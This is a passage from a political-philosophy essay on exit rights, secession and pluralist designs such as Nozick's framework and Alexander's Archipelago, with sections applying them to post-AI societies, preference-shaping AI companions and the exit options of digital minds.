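In the Union of Liberty, the rule protects every individual everywhere. People may still live without private property or free speech if they have agreed to it, but a community that never asked for its members' consent cannot continue. Kukathas suggests that this might rule out the Hutterites, a religious group who hold their goods in common. Children are a harder case, because parents everywhere restrict them without their consent, and communities disagree about when childhood ends. The Union therefore needs a court with final authority to decide what counts as liberty and who has consented to lose it, and the most powerful groups will try to capture that court.

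Kukathas reluctantly chooses the Federation. He concedes that even slavery could be lawful there. But he thinks it is a mistake to control abuses of power by creating a greater power to enforce what is right, because nothing guarantees that the greater power will do so. His example is the United States, whose founders wrote a constitution for a free people that left many people enslaved.

The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester objects that Kukathas never says what liberty is and hasn't shown that enforcing it requires a monopoly on law. If Lester is right, several rival agencies might free captives without any of them becoming supreme. That would offer some reassurance in a world of many powers, but not under a unified order, which already has a supreme power. Kukathas's objection would still apply even if the order promised to behave as if it were one island among many.

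### Alexander's Archipelago and UniGov

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Alexander arrived at a similar picture by starting from a puzzle about harm. If the law may forbid only direct harms, such as assault and theft, it can't ban tobacco billboards, even though some people will get cancer because of them. If it may also forbid indirect harms, every faction can say that the others' ways of life damage society, and the factions are back to fighting over whose way of life to ban.

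His solution is to let them live apart. He imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservative Christians form one community, supporters of unregulated business form another, and a few people who want to lose weight form a third, where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. Each community has a charter and chooses its own form of government, from absolute monarchy to direct democracy.

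The wizard then organises the communities into a united government, or UniGov, with the following jobs:

- It keeps the peace. Every community contributes to a common military, which stops any of them from invading another.
- It deals with spillovers. If some communities' carbon emissions threaten the rest, UniGov makes them stop, by force if need be.
- It keeps out unwanted influence. Each community decides how much contact it wants with the outside, and nobody may beam films at it that it has chosen to avoid.
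- It gets people out. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and ask for a free ticket to another community. If the neighbours try to stop her or threaten her family, UniGov burns their city.
- It looks after children. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and its representatives teach every child about the other communities and how to ask to leave.
- It runs a capital, meant to be bland and neutral, which takes anybody who wants to come.
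- It discourages tax-dodging. People who use a high-tax community's schools and then move away before paying for anyone else's may owe extra tax, perhaps to UniGov itself.
- It helps new communities to start. A group with enough support gets a ship and uninhabited land.

Alexander says that UniGov does very little apart from the rules on children and taxes, and he compares it to Nozick's minimal state. But those are large exceptions, and free transport is another. Several of UniGov's extra jobs repair the gaps that Nozick saw between his model and the real world. The ticket lowers the cost of moving and the class tackles ignorance of the alternatives. UniGov is really an example of what Bader had in mind when he suggested that a more-than-minimal state might bring people closer to utopia. (The burning of cities is presumably a joke. The daughter who wanted to leave would lose her family along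 with her captors.)

He expects easy exit to make communities treat people better. If workers can leave for the communally owned factory down the road, the old factory's owners will have to let them unionise. This is the same restraint Hirschman described, and it has the same limits here.

Alexander also doubts that many people would use UniGov's ticket. Americans can already move to any of fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, and Canada is next door, yet few people move for political reasons. Property, jobs, friends and family keep them where they are, and the ticket covers only the fare. He concludes that the Archipelago isn't a practical plan, partly because the real world has no empty frontier. He still favors moving in that direction where possible, for instance by letting a conservative Christian law school in Canada keep its own rules, or by letting online subcultures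 set theirs.

The LessWrong post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* objects that a world with a wizard and unlimited land is too unlike ours to teach us anything. The critic also predicts that communities would keep splitting, because everybody imagines that strict rules are for other people. Anyone facing a quarrel or punishment would leave to found a new island, until each island had one or two inhabitants. At the same time, the critic argues, the need to be self-sustaining would favour large communities, and people would put up with oppression in them for the sake of the goods they produce.

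The critic also asks who serves in UniGov's military, who controls it, and who chooses the teachers and the curriculum. Islanders pay taxes to a government in which, as far as the story shows, they have no say, and Alexander simply imagines that they are happy to pay.

The best reply in the discussion was that every model leaves things out, and a good one highlights something important. On this view, people can use the Archipelago to judge real choices by asking whether each would bring the world closer to it. The secession of California or Texas from the United States, for example, would be a step towards it. This reply adequately answers the complaint about the wizard. The prediction that communities would fray looks weak for a different reason, since Alexander's evidence is that people hardly move even when moving is easy.

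But the reply does not address who controls UniGov. That matters a great deal for a unified order, which would have a UniGov, though it may not matter to someone judging a law school in Canada, where none is involved.

The three designs differ most in what happens to a person whose community won't let her go:

| | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | A minimal state | Many authorities, none supreme | UniGov, with a common military |
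| What they enforce | Individual rights, contracts, peace between communities | Peace between communities | Peace, free exit, limits on spillovers and unwanted media, child-rearing laws, some taxes |
| If a community holds someone captive | The state frees her, unless she agreed to stay | She may escape or appoint rescuers, but nobody owes her a rescue | UniGov frees her and punishes the community |
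| How a new community starts | Founders find willing members and their own resources | People associate as they choose, without subsidy | Founders gather support, and UniGov supplies a ship and land |

A captive is best off under UniGov, provided that UniGov does what Alexander imagines. Kukathas worries that it might not. To free captives, UniGov must decide who is one, and its decision on whether a daughter is staying freely in a strict religious community is final, like that of the court in the Union of Liberty. Judging by UniGov's laws on children, Alexander probably wouldn't think the freedom to leave is enough to protect her.

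New communities also depend on the enforcer for land. Nozick's founders need both members and land, but he says much more about members. Alexander has the wizard provide the land. Where every habitable place already belongs to somebody, a right to start a community is of little use unless someone gives up territory. An enforcer that hands out sites can also decide which groups get one.

### What writers on advanced AI have made of these designs

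Interest in these ideas revived when people began to ask what a good world after superintelligence would look like. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill (2026) proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society has a good chance of reaching one of the best futures open to it, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He argues against trying to design the final society, since almost every past utopia now looks appalling. He also argues that solving problems one at a time isn't enough, because AI may bring many huge ones at once and people will need some way to rank them.

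MacAskill's precise definition is that a viatopia has an expected value of at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of a worthless future is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60,

so it qualifies. With a 40% chance of success it would not. He doesn't say in detail what a viatopia would contain, but suggests material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, open options, and ways of deliberating in which better arguments tend to win.

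In a footnote, MacAskill counts Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago as possible viatopias, along with the "morally exploratory world" from his own earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. Nozick's main reason for having many communities was that people differ, and that reason would always hold. MacAskill relies mainly on an argument that Nozick used as a fallback, in which people's free choices are supposed to let the best societies win out over time.

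It then has to assume, as Nozick did not have to, that people tend to move to societies that are better and not just richer or more seductive. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, doubted that most people have the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values, and thought AI might make matters worse. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why anyone should be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. He also noted that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power. That omission matters to the argument about communities because, if one agency decides which communities may form, the ones that flourish will reflect what it permits as well as what people prefer.

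MacAskill also wants the structures of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The communities would therefore stay open to change under an arrangement that is hard to alter. Bader's point that inhabitants can choose anything except the framework applies here too, and the consequences would last much longer.

Max Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, reports that Nozick's idea has become perhaps the nearest thing to a consensus on a desirable future among effective altruists, rationalists and people who work on AI alignment. He adds that few of them have asked how it would work. He worries mostly about culture. One culture might use AI-driven persuasion to absorb all the others, or communities might defend themselves against this so thoroughly that nobody could get in or out. He wants something like a democratic world federation that guarantees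 free movement and helps dissatisfied groups found new communities. The closest thing he sees today is charter cities, which are new towns with special laws.

He also proposes a new version of UniGov, a "moral parliament" in which an AI agent speaks for each culture, settles disputes with the other agents and helps them find compromises. This partly answers the LessWrong critic, since the islanders would have a voice in the government above them. But because each agent represents a whole culture, a dissident in Aldermoor would have an AI arguing for the valley's values, which may be the ones she objects to. Somebody would also have to decide which groups count as cultures.

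Ramsahoye's enforcer would protect communities from interference only while they let people come and go, and it might use non-violent measures to dismantle a regime that trapped its members. He thinks expansionist cultures would have to be excluded from the federation, or possibly even eliminated, if defences against cultural manipulation proved too weak. Nozick was content to let resentful imperialists keep their community. Ramsahoye is less sure that this would be safe in a world with powerful AI, because a culture can spread by persuasion without sending an army that the enforcer could stop at the border.

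*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups ideas like Nozick's as "liberal pluralist" visions, one of five families it describes. In a second family, AI makes everyone so rich that people gain more from cooperation than from conflict. A third contains viatopia and similar halfway states. In the fourth, humanity makes a deal with its AI successors for a limited share of the universe. In the fifth, humanity lets AI work out what people would want if they knew more and reflected longer.

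Liberal pluralism is easy to confuse with viatopia because both are meant to avoid fixing the world's values too early. A viatopia keeps options open because people don't yet know what is best, and it could close some of them once they did. A liberal pluralist objects to domination itself. She would accept everybody freely coming to share one way of life, but she would object if a wise AI imposed values on them, even if it knew those values were correct.

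Liberal pluralists rely on exit to ensure that nobody can be trapped in someone else's utopia. The survey notes that this assumes there is somewhere to go, that people will agree on the framework while disagreeing about nearly everything else, and that exit can still mean something when some parties are vastly more capable than others. It also identifies a gap in this approach. Incentives alone don't secure a right to leave, so some institution has to uphold it against even the strongest community. That institution must be able to overrule every community, and nobody can leave its reach. The survey calls this the "non-exitable enforcement layer". The first of the other families may not have this gap, because incentives may be enough to sustain cooperation where abundance makes it beneficial.

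It concludes that the layer is probably not a fatal problem, since classical liberals have long accepted the state in that role. But liberal states have always had neighbours, and some of their unhappiest citizens have moved there. Even Alexander's islanders are proud of UniGov partly because they can compare it with what he calls "the barbaric outside world".

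## When is a person free to leave a community?

An enforcer that upholds a right to leave needs some way to tell who is really free to leave. The Aldermoor nurse is an easy case because she has savings and a skill that any city wants. Suppose one of her neighbours left school at twelve, married at seventeen a man her parents chose, has three small children and has never handled money. She has the same legal right as the nurse. If that right is enough to make her free, the community may treat her more or less as it likes, as long as nobody stops her from leaving. If it isn't enough, she needs something more, and political theorists disagree about what that is and who owes it to her.

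### Those who most need to leave

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argued that the people with most reason to leave a community are often the least able to do it, because the same disadvantages that give them reasons to leave also make leaving harder. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger and have less say in whom they marry. They grow up expecting to depend on a husband, and many learn to distrust their own judgement.

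Okin also thought that women who can't leave have less influence at home, because nobody takes a threat to leave seriously from someone who couldn't manage alone. Other people's ability to leave may not help these women either. The engineers of Aldermoor protected the farmers only while the council had to treat everyone alike, and a community with separate rules for men and women doesn't have to do that.

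Such a woman may also not want to leave at all. In *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, the legal scholar Miriam Zucker (2022) notes that a woman who leaves may lose property, custody of her children, and her family and friends. In some places no wider society would take her in. Zucker is just as critical of the usual alternative, state prosecution, because a woman whose husband or father goes to prison may end up poorer and more distressed than before.

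Zucker proposes "gradational exit", in which a member can withdraw from one practice or one part of community life and keep the rest. The state should remove obstacles to this, in her view, for instance by giving minority women fair access to welfare and legal aid. She thinks states owe these women this help because their own discrimination helped make them vulnerable. In Aldermoor, the neighbour might get her divorce from the order's courts and still live in the valley and attend its church. But the church might answer that people who pick and choose among its rules are not members, and expel her.

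### What leaving costs, and who may reduce it

Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), divided the costs of leaving a group into three kinds. Intrinsic costs are the loss of goods that only membership can provide. An excommunicated Catholic, for example, can no longer take communion, and no government could supply a substitute. Associative costs come from how other members use their freedom, as when her old friends stop inviting her to dinner. A state could perhaps force them to see her, but Barry thought this would violate their freedom of association. External costs are penalties the group has no right to impose, such as getting her sacked from a job that has nothing to do with the church. The state can reduce these costs, and Barry thought it should.

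Under this scheme, a state may address only some of the burdens of leaving a community, and the rest can be enough to make someone stay. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, describes research by Sawitri Saharso on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law let them divorce like anyone else. But they had grown up believing that a wife owes her husband unconditional obedience, that marriage is what makes her a mature woman, and that their religion forbids divorce and remarriage. Parents who took a daughter back would have shared her disgrace.

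The violence in these marriages is a crime that a state can punish. The shame is an associative cost and the lost standing an intrinsic one, so on Barry's view the state must not interfere with either. Fagan objects that theorists assume everyone is about equally able to leave. He thinks the usual right of exit offers some redress to a woman who faces a ban or a threatened penalty, but not to one who would lose her sense of who she is by leaving. He accepts that many people leave and do well, and he doesn't claim that culture makes up the whole of anyone's identity.

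Property is harder to classify. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members of a Hutterite colony in Manitoba who had been expelled for joining another church asked the courts to divide the colony's assets and give them a share. The Supreme Court of Canada refused. The members had accepted rules under which all property, even the clothes a member left in, belonged to the colony, and anyone who left or was expelled had no claim on it. The majority saw no breach of religious freedom in enforcing those rules. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion and that a church can't make rules that take this freedom away.

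The loss looks intrinsic to the colony, since common ownership is part of the Hutterite faith and a right to cash out would change that faith. The expelled members would see an external cost, because they need money for rent whatever they believe. Suppose a colony of 100 adults has land and equipment worth $10 million. If each member could leave with an equal share of $100,000 and 30 did so, the colony would have to find $3 million, probably by selling land that the other 70 farm. If leavers got nothing, the colony would keep its land, but someone who had worked there for thirty years would start again with no money. A fixed payment of $20,000 to each of the 30 would cost the colony $600,000, which it might survive.

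Canadian law later gave Hutterites some procedural protection against expulsion. In *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada set aside an expulsion because the colony had not given the member proper notice. Notice gives members a chance to argue their case, but they still lose everything if they are expelled.

### Kukathas's reply

Kukathas, whose archipelago depends on the freedom to leave, denies that leaving has to be easy. Every choice means giving something up. If an employer raises a worker's pay to keep her, she gives up more by resigning, but nobody would say that the employer has wronged her or made her less free. On his account, a community's only duty to its members is not to hold them by force.

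Kukathas applies this to a woman he calls Fatima, who lives as a wife and mother in her village and wants nothing else. He considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she doesn't know that she could live any other way. A post on the economics blog Econlib (2010) similarly argues that Amish women, who live under intense social pressure in a very patriarchal community, are just as free as other American women because the law lets them leave. It adds that holding them with threats of violence would be a terrible crime, whereas their actual situation is objectionable but "far from awful".

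Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, accept Kukathas's aim of letting people live by their convictions but think Fatima is too convenient an example, because she has no complaint. They imagine Meliha, who lives in a similar village and finds its treatment of women outrageous. She stays because she doesn't know that women live differently elsewhere. Nobody coerces her, yet she lives in a way her conscience rejects, which is what Kukathas wanted to prevent.

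Telling Meliha about other places would not be enough. She might die on the journey, or arrive without the skills to live decently, which the village had kept her from acquiring. The comparison with the employer fails here because the worker who turns down a pay rise still has a tolerable life ahead of her. Meliha's options outside the village are all miserable, and the village deliberately made them so. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that freedom to leave requires capabilities: honest information about the alternatives and one's own situation, the ability to assess both, and the means to live decently in at least one other place.

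Baccarini and Perhat answer the possible objection that people disagree about what counts as a decent life by citing Barry's observation that people who want to hurt each other have always used much the same methods, such as pain, hunger, confinement and humiliation. Barry also discussed critics who regretted the end of smallpox in India because a goddess who protected people from the disease had lost her purpose. But her worshippers had prayed to her because they wanted to be healthy.

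Kukathas also replies that the leaders of Meliha's village have their own consciences, and may sincerely believe that it is wrong to prepare women for life elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat think this argument would justify too much. If conscience entitles the leaders to keep Meliha ignorant, it is hard to see why it doesn't also entitle them to lock her in or force their rules on the next village, both of which Kukathas forbids. Claiming a right to live by one's own conscience is different from claiming a right to decide how someone else will live by hers.

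They seem to have the better argument, but under their rule someone has to check whether every village is giving its members these capabilities. An enforcer of Kukathas's rule would only have to look for force, while an enforcer of theirs would have to inspect schools, and he wanted nobody to have that kind of authority.

### Children and schooling

Adults who can leave a community mostly learned how as children, so the dispute is often about how a community may treat its children. Kukathas admits that his scheme leaves children at the mercy of their groups. Baccarini and Perhat call children prospective subjects of conscience and say that parents have no right to remove their children's options in advance.

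The classic case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the US Supreme Court's decision on Amish schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three fathers kept children of fourteen and fifteen at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined them five dollars each. The Supreme Court found that the law violated the fathers' religious freedom. Chief Justice Burger wrote that high school would expose Amish children to worldly values at the age when they had to take up Amish life, and that one or two more years of school would add little to their training on the farm.

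Burger also considered the children who might one day leave. He found nothing in the record to suggest that people with Amish habits of hard work and reliability would have trouble finding jobs. But the court did not ask whether a fourteen-year-old would know enough about other ways of life to want a different one. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the judges had weighed only the parents' interests against the state's. One daughter, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her family's objection to high school, but nobody had asked the other two children for their views.

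Critics of the decision often appeal to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an "open future", meaning an education that lets her choose later among many ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that removing a child from school early closes off many of them. But every upbringing closes off some ways of life, and a child from a city suburb has little chance of becoming a good Amish farmer. Governments can also abuse the idea. In Xinjiang, China has kept people under eighteen out of mosques and forbidden the Uighur language in classrooms, and it defends these policies partly as keeping children's futures open. A unified order that disliked Aldermoor's religion could use the same argument there.

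### What an AI enforcer could give people who want to leave

The political theorist William Galston, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set four conditions for a meaningful right to leave. People must know that alternatives exist, and they must be able to assess them. They must have what he called psychological independence, meaning that they are free of brainwashing and able to act on their own conclusions. They must also be equipped to take part in some other way of life.

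With capable AI, an enforcer could meet most of these conditions at little cost. An adviser on a cheap device could tell the Aldermoor neighbour, in her own dialect, what a flat on the coast costs and how a court would probably decide on custody. A driverless car could collect her at night. Afterwards, a tutor could patiently teach her to read a lease and practise a trade. Psychological independence is harder to provide. An adviser persuasive enough to give her confidence in her own judgement could also talk her into leaving, and perhaps nobody, including her, could tell which it had done.

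Money from the enforcer would largely solve the problem in *Hofer*. If the order paid every leaver 20,000 dollars out of general taxes, leavers would have money to start a new life and the colony would keep its land. But the colony would also have less reason to treat its members well, because it would lose only their labour when they left, and machines might replace that. If the payment were two million dollars, contented people would leave poor communities for the money, and the enforcer could empty any unwanted community without using force.

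Money does not settle who keeps the children when one parent leaves. If a mother takes them with her, their father loses them. If the rule is that children stay in the community, she will probably stay too. Custody law might therefore affect mothers' freedom to leave more than any amount of transport. The order would have to write that law, and it could hardly be neutral between the parent who leaves and the parent who stays.

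### Communities that design what their members want

Communities have always tried to raise children who will want to stay, and have never fully succeeded. Advanced AI could make success much more likely. A community might give each child an AI companion from birth that detects the first signs of restlessness and gently discourages them. Eventually, the community might alter brains directly, or write the values of digital members into their code. The formula for the heaviest burden a ruler can impose depends on a resident's own estimate of how life at home compares with life elsewhere. A council that could set that estimate could keep her without improving life at home or blocking her exit.

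Kukathas would consider these people free. Fagan quotes him as writing that "A person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free", since freedom depends on whether people may act on their preferences, not on where those preferences came from. Baccarini and Perhat offer a counterexample in which Meghan, a judge, follows her best judgement and convicts a man, not knowing that an intelligence agency has decided the verdict by keeping evidence from her.

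Meghan would change her mind if she saw the missing file, but a woman with designed preferences could read every file and still not want to leave. She might pass any test of capabilities, with full information, a good education, money and a car, because the design has affected only what she cares about. Baccarini and Perhat's standard protects Meliha, but to protect this woman it would also need a condition about how people came to have their preferences.

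The number of people who leave a community is evidence of how good it is, provided that people in bad communities want to leave and can. If members are free to leave a harsh community and none do, that is some evidence that they find it tolerable. But a community that designs its members' wants will lose nobody however it treats them, so it can't be judged by how many people leave.

A complete absence of departures may even be a bad sign. Take a village of 100 people and suppose that, if it is good and its members' wants are their own, each has a 1% chance of leaving in any year, for love or work or out of curiosity. The chance that nobody leaves all year is

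0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the village has designed its members to stay, the chance is 1. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after a year with no departures, put the chance that the village is good at

0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 1) ≈ 0.27.

A designer could get around this by making one resident in a hundred want to leave each year. The two villages would then produce identical records, so an observer could not tell the villages apart, however many years the records covered.

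Not everyone who stays in a restrictive community is a victim of conditioning. In a reply to Okin, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh described Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated. He argued that French feminists who saw only subordination had misread them. An observer could learn why the girls wore headscarves by talking to them, since they could explain their reasons, but people with designed preferences might explain theirs just as well.

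### Would safeguards work?

Most writers propose education as the safeguard. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* argues that schools need only make pupils reasonably able to leave if membership grows too painful, not turn them into people who rationally choose all their beliefs. Religious parents might accept that goal. Such an education would help Meliha a good deal, but it does nothing for someone whose community has made sure that membership never feels painful. Lessons at six may also come too late for a child whose companion has shaped her wants since birth.

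The philosopher Michael Otsuka, whom Baccarini and Perhat discuss, would require more. In his egalitarian version of the archipelago, even a theocracy must teach children enough to make an informed choice among societies and equip them to leave without harm to their well-being. Otsuka concedes that this could threaten the survival of illiberal communities. Baccarini and Perhat reply that the leaders of such communities will then refuse, so somebody outside will have to force them, which turns the archipelago into something like an ordinary liberal state. A unified order would already have the power to force them, but it would still have to decide which communities it was willing to lose as a result.

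A second possibility is contact with outsiders. Amish teenagers have Rumspringa, a period of looser rules before they decide whether to be baptised, though according to the Econlib post, parents monitor girls heavily even then. The order could offer every eighteen-year-old in Aldermoor a year on the coast, away from the valley's AI, with a guaranteed right to return. This would remedy their ignorance of life outside, and it might cure fear or a dependence that wears off with distance. If all of them came home, however, nobody would know whether they returned because the valley was a good place to live or because its designers had shaped them to prefer it. The coast's AI systems might also persuade some visitors to stay who would otherwise have gone back.

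Only limits on designing minds deal with the problem directly. Nozick needed such a limit even in his thought experiment, which forbids imagining people whose wants guarantee that they will stay. A law could forbid shaping a mind to make it unwilling to leave, but that purpose would be hard to prove. Parents may teach a child to love the valley, its dialect and its God, and a community could combine thousands of such lessons, each harmless on its own, into a design that always makes people want to stay.

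A ban on particular methods would be easier to enforce. It could cover editing an adult's values without her informed consent, or giving young children companions that the community controls. But it would also affect some parents with innocent motives, and designers would look for methods it didn't mention. To enforce it, the order would need access to nurseries, clinics and source code in every community, including those that had joined to be left alone. It is still probably the most promising of these safeguards, because it applies before the community has formed the child's wants. After that, neither her testimony nor her behaviour is much use as evidence.

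### Minds that can't leave their hardware

Some members of a future community might be digital minds, which run on computers and have interests that matter morally. Nobody knows whether any exist yet. If they do, most of the law on leaving doesn't fit them. The neighbour can leave on foot, but a digital mind in Aldermoor's data centre can leave only if someone sends its files to another machine, and it can go on living there only if someone pays for the computing power. It might not even own the files it consists of, because the valley may claim them as its property. The expelled Hutterites were in a similar position, since under their colony's rules they did not own even their clothes.

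Copying makes a digital mind's right to leave even harder to guarantee. Suppose that the order sends the mind's files to the coast while the original keeps running in the valley. The copy on the coast is free, but the original has not left. A right to leave would therefore have to forbid the host from running a copy against its will, and the enforcer would have to check that no hidden backup remained, which is far harder than checking whether a person has left a building.

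*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists digital minds among the challenges people should prepare for early. A possible minimum standard is that any such mind can have itself switched off. This requires no destination or money, and it would limit how long a mind could suffer against its will. But it is a very low standard, because the only exit it guarantees is ending one's existence. Baccarini and Perhat denied that Meliha was free to leave when the journey would probably kill her.

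Something like Zucker's gradational exit might offer more. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. A model that ends a conversation gets out of one situation but stays on the same hardware, under the same owner. The owner could also let a model refuse certain tasks or ask for a pause.

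These options help a digital mind only if it is willing to use them, and developers shape that willingness in training. They could train a mind never to ask to stop, whatever happens to it, more easily than any village could raise a child that way. A ban on designing minds to stay would therefore have to cover training. Because developers can't avoid giving a digital mind preferences, the law would have to specify which ones they may not give it, perhaps starting with indifference to its own suffering.

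## On what grounds may a community secede, and what have legal rights to secede achieved?

A community that wants to secede has more to justify than a person who wants to move. When the nurse leaves Aldermoor, her neighbours keep the government they had, but if the whole valley secedes, some residents end up in a new state that they voted against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* also cites the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's point that secessionists take part of a state's territory as well as ceasing to obey it.

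Secession raises fewer problems when both sides agree to it, as Norway and Sweden did in 1905. Philosophers argue mostly about unilateral secession, in which a community leaves without the state's consent or any constitutional procedure. They also ask whether the community has only a liberty to leave, or a claim that obliges the state not to stop it.

### Secession as a remedy for injustice

The philosopher Allen Buchanan compares secession to revolution. In his view, a state that treats its people justly has a valid claim to its territory, and a group may leave unilaterally only as a last resort against serious and persistent injustice. *Secession as a remedial right* (2007) lists three kinds of injustice that he thinks can justify leaving: violations of human rights, unjust annexation, and systematic breaches of earlier agreements on self-government. For example, the Soviet Union unjustly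 annexed the Baltic states in 1940, and Serbia breached an agreement on self-government when it destroyed Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. Buchanan has since considered adding a fourth kind, a state's refusal even to negotiate about self-government with a group that has a reasonable claim to it.

The theory gives states a reason to behave well, since a just state can expect to keep its territory. It also explains why a state loses its claim to land where it fails to provide justice, because providing justice there was the reason it held the land.

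But Norwegians suffered no grave injustice under the Swedish crown, and it seems unreasonable to have required them to prove one before leaving. Buchanan can reply that Sweden consented in the end, and that his theory restricts only unilateral secession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still argues that he undervalues self-government where little could go wrong. It contrasts Norway with Croatia, whose departure from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s helped set off a war in a region with recent memories of massacre. Requiring proof of serious injustice looks sensible where the danger of violence is high but excessive where it is low. Buchanan's latest work moves toward this view by making the right to secede depend on whether existing institutions can contain the risks. That seems an improvement, though the theory's answer now varies from place to place.

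### Secession by choice

Other philosophers think a territorial majority may secede from a state that has done nothing wrong. Harry Beran argues from each person's freedom of association that a political community is legitimate only if membership is voluntary. He concludes that the majority in any part of a state may take that part out of it (Freeman 1999, *The right to self-determination in international politics*).

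In *A Theory of Secession* (2005), Wellman agrees that citizens have never really consented to their states. He argues that voting isn't consent, because no ballot includes the option of no government. He compares voters to a kidnap victim who says she would rather be shot than stabbed, but who hasn't thereby agreed to be shot. But he thinks an unlimited freedom to withdraw would lead to anarchy, because a state could not keep the peace if places scattered across its territory were outside its authority.

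Wellman justifies states by what they do, such as protecting basic rights and keeping order, and gives a group the right to secede if both it and the remaining state could still do these things. He compares a state's authority over a region to a parent's authority over a child, which ends once the child can manage alone. He says he is no fan of secession, and likens his position to defending no-fault divorce while believing that too many couples separate.

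Critics worry that rich regions would use such a right to stop supporting poor ones. Wellman answers that wealthy people may divorce poorer spouses but often have to keep supporting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that courts enforce those payments, whereas no court could make a newly independent state keep paying its former neighbours. A unified order could provide such a court, but only if the departing community remained under its jurisdiction for those payments.

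A right that belongs to any local majority also seems to have no stopping point. Suppose 30,000 of Aldermoor's 50,000 residents want independence and 20,000 don't. In the lower valley, 28,000 are for it and 7,000 against. In the upper valley, only 2,000 are for it and 13,000 against. If the whole valley leaves, 20,000 people end up in a state they didn't want. Beran would require independent Aldermoor to let the upper valley go back. That reduces the number to

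7,000 + 2,000 = 9,000.

The second secession has more than halved the problem. But the dam is in the upper valley, and the 2,000 may live in a village whose residents want their own vote.

Beran gives four answers to the fear that secession would lead to endless division. Secession is almost never justified if it leads to war. Short of war, freedom outweighs the inconvenience of many small states. Groups will usually see that they gain little by splitting further, and sensible states will make concessions before groups break away. Wellman relies on his requirement that a new state be able to function, which very small groups have trouble meeting. *Secession and Political Capacity* argues that Wellman's theory may still extend the right to much smaller groups and even individuals, and welcomes this as tolerance for small-scale political organisation.

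Capable AI would probably weaken both practical limits on splitting. A village of 2,000 can't staff a hospital or a court of appeal today, but with AI doctors and judges it might manage. (Aldermoor's secessionists, who want human judges, would need more people than a village that didn't mind.)

### Secession by nations

*National Self-Determination* (Margalit and Raz, 1990) gives the right to self-determination to groups whose common culture shapes many parts of their members' lives, from work to marriage. People usually grow up in such a group instead of joining it, and belonging to it affects how they see themselves and how others see them. The supporters of Tottenham Football Club, for example, are not such a group. Margalit and Raz think it reasonable to let a group that qualifies decide whether it needs a state, because its members' well-being depends partly on whether the group prospers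 and is respected.

They attach several conditions. The group must form a substantial majority in the territory, and an overwhelming majority must have a lasting wish for independence. The new state must be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and there must be measures to prevent serious damage to other countries. The group must also want independence for the right reasons. For example, Katanga, a mineral-rich province that broke away from the Congo in 1960, could not claim the right merely to keep its uranium mines for itself.

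David Miller defends nations on somewhat different grounds. He thinks people owe more to fellow nationals than to strangers, and that this loyalty makes them willing to share wealth and to trust one another in a democracy. He concludes only that nations have a "strong claim" to their own state, though other considerations may outweigh it. Freeman notes that Miller is reluctant to break up existing states even when they contain nations with serious grievances.

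Almost every state contains several nations, often on the same land, so giving one nation its own state leaves members of the others as minorities within it. The legal philosopher Matthew Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make forced population transfers almost inevitable in practice, although no major theorist endorses such transfers. Margalit and Raz require a substantial majority, which they say prevents independence from creating a minority problem as large as the one it solves. On their view, a group with no majority anywhere has no right to a state, though decision-makers must still consider its interests. The majority requirement protects against the worst cases, but a small minority in the new state has to rely on the new government's promises. Beran would let that minority secede in turn if it had a territory of its own.

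### Who owns the valley?

Each of these theories must also explain why a seceding community may take the land with it. A pensioner on the coast might say that her taxes helped to build Aldermoor's dam and that the valley is part of her country, even if she has never been there. The usual reply is that people who live in a place have a stronger interest in it than people who might visit, especially if the residents' work and customs depend on it.

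That reply doesn't settle how far back to look. If the valley's present residents arrived fifty years ago, after an earlier population was driven out, Margalit and Raz would at first give the right to the exiles. Over time, the residents' claim becomes as good as the exiles', because old injustices should not upset the lives of people who did no wrong. Buchanan faces the same question about how long a claim against annexation lasts. Beran appeals at different points to tradition, communal need, just acquisition and a fair share of the Earth, and Freeman complains that he never fits these together.

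### Would a just order have to let anyone go?

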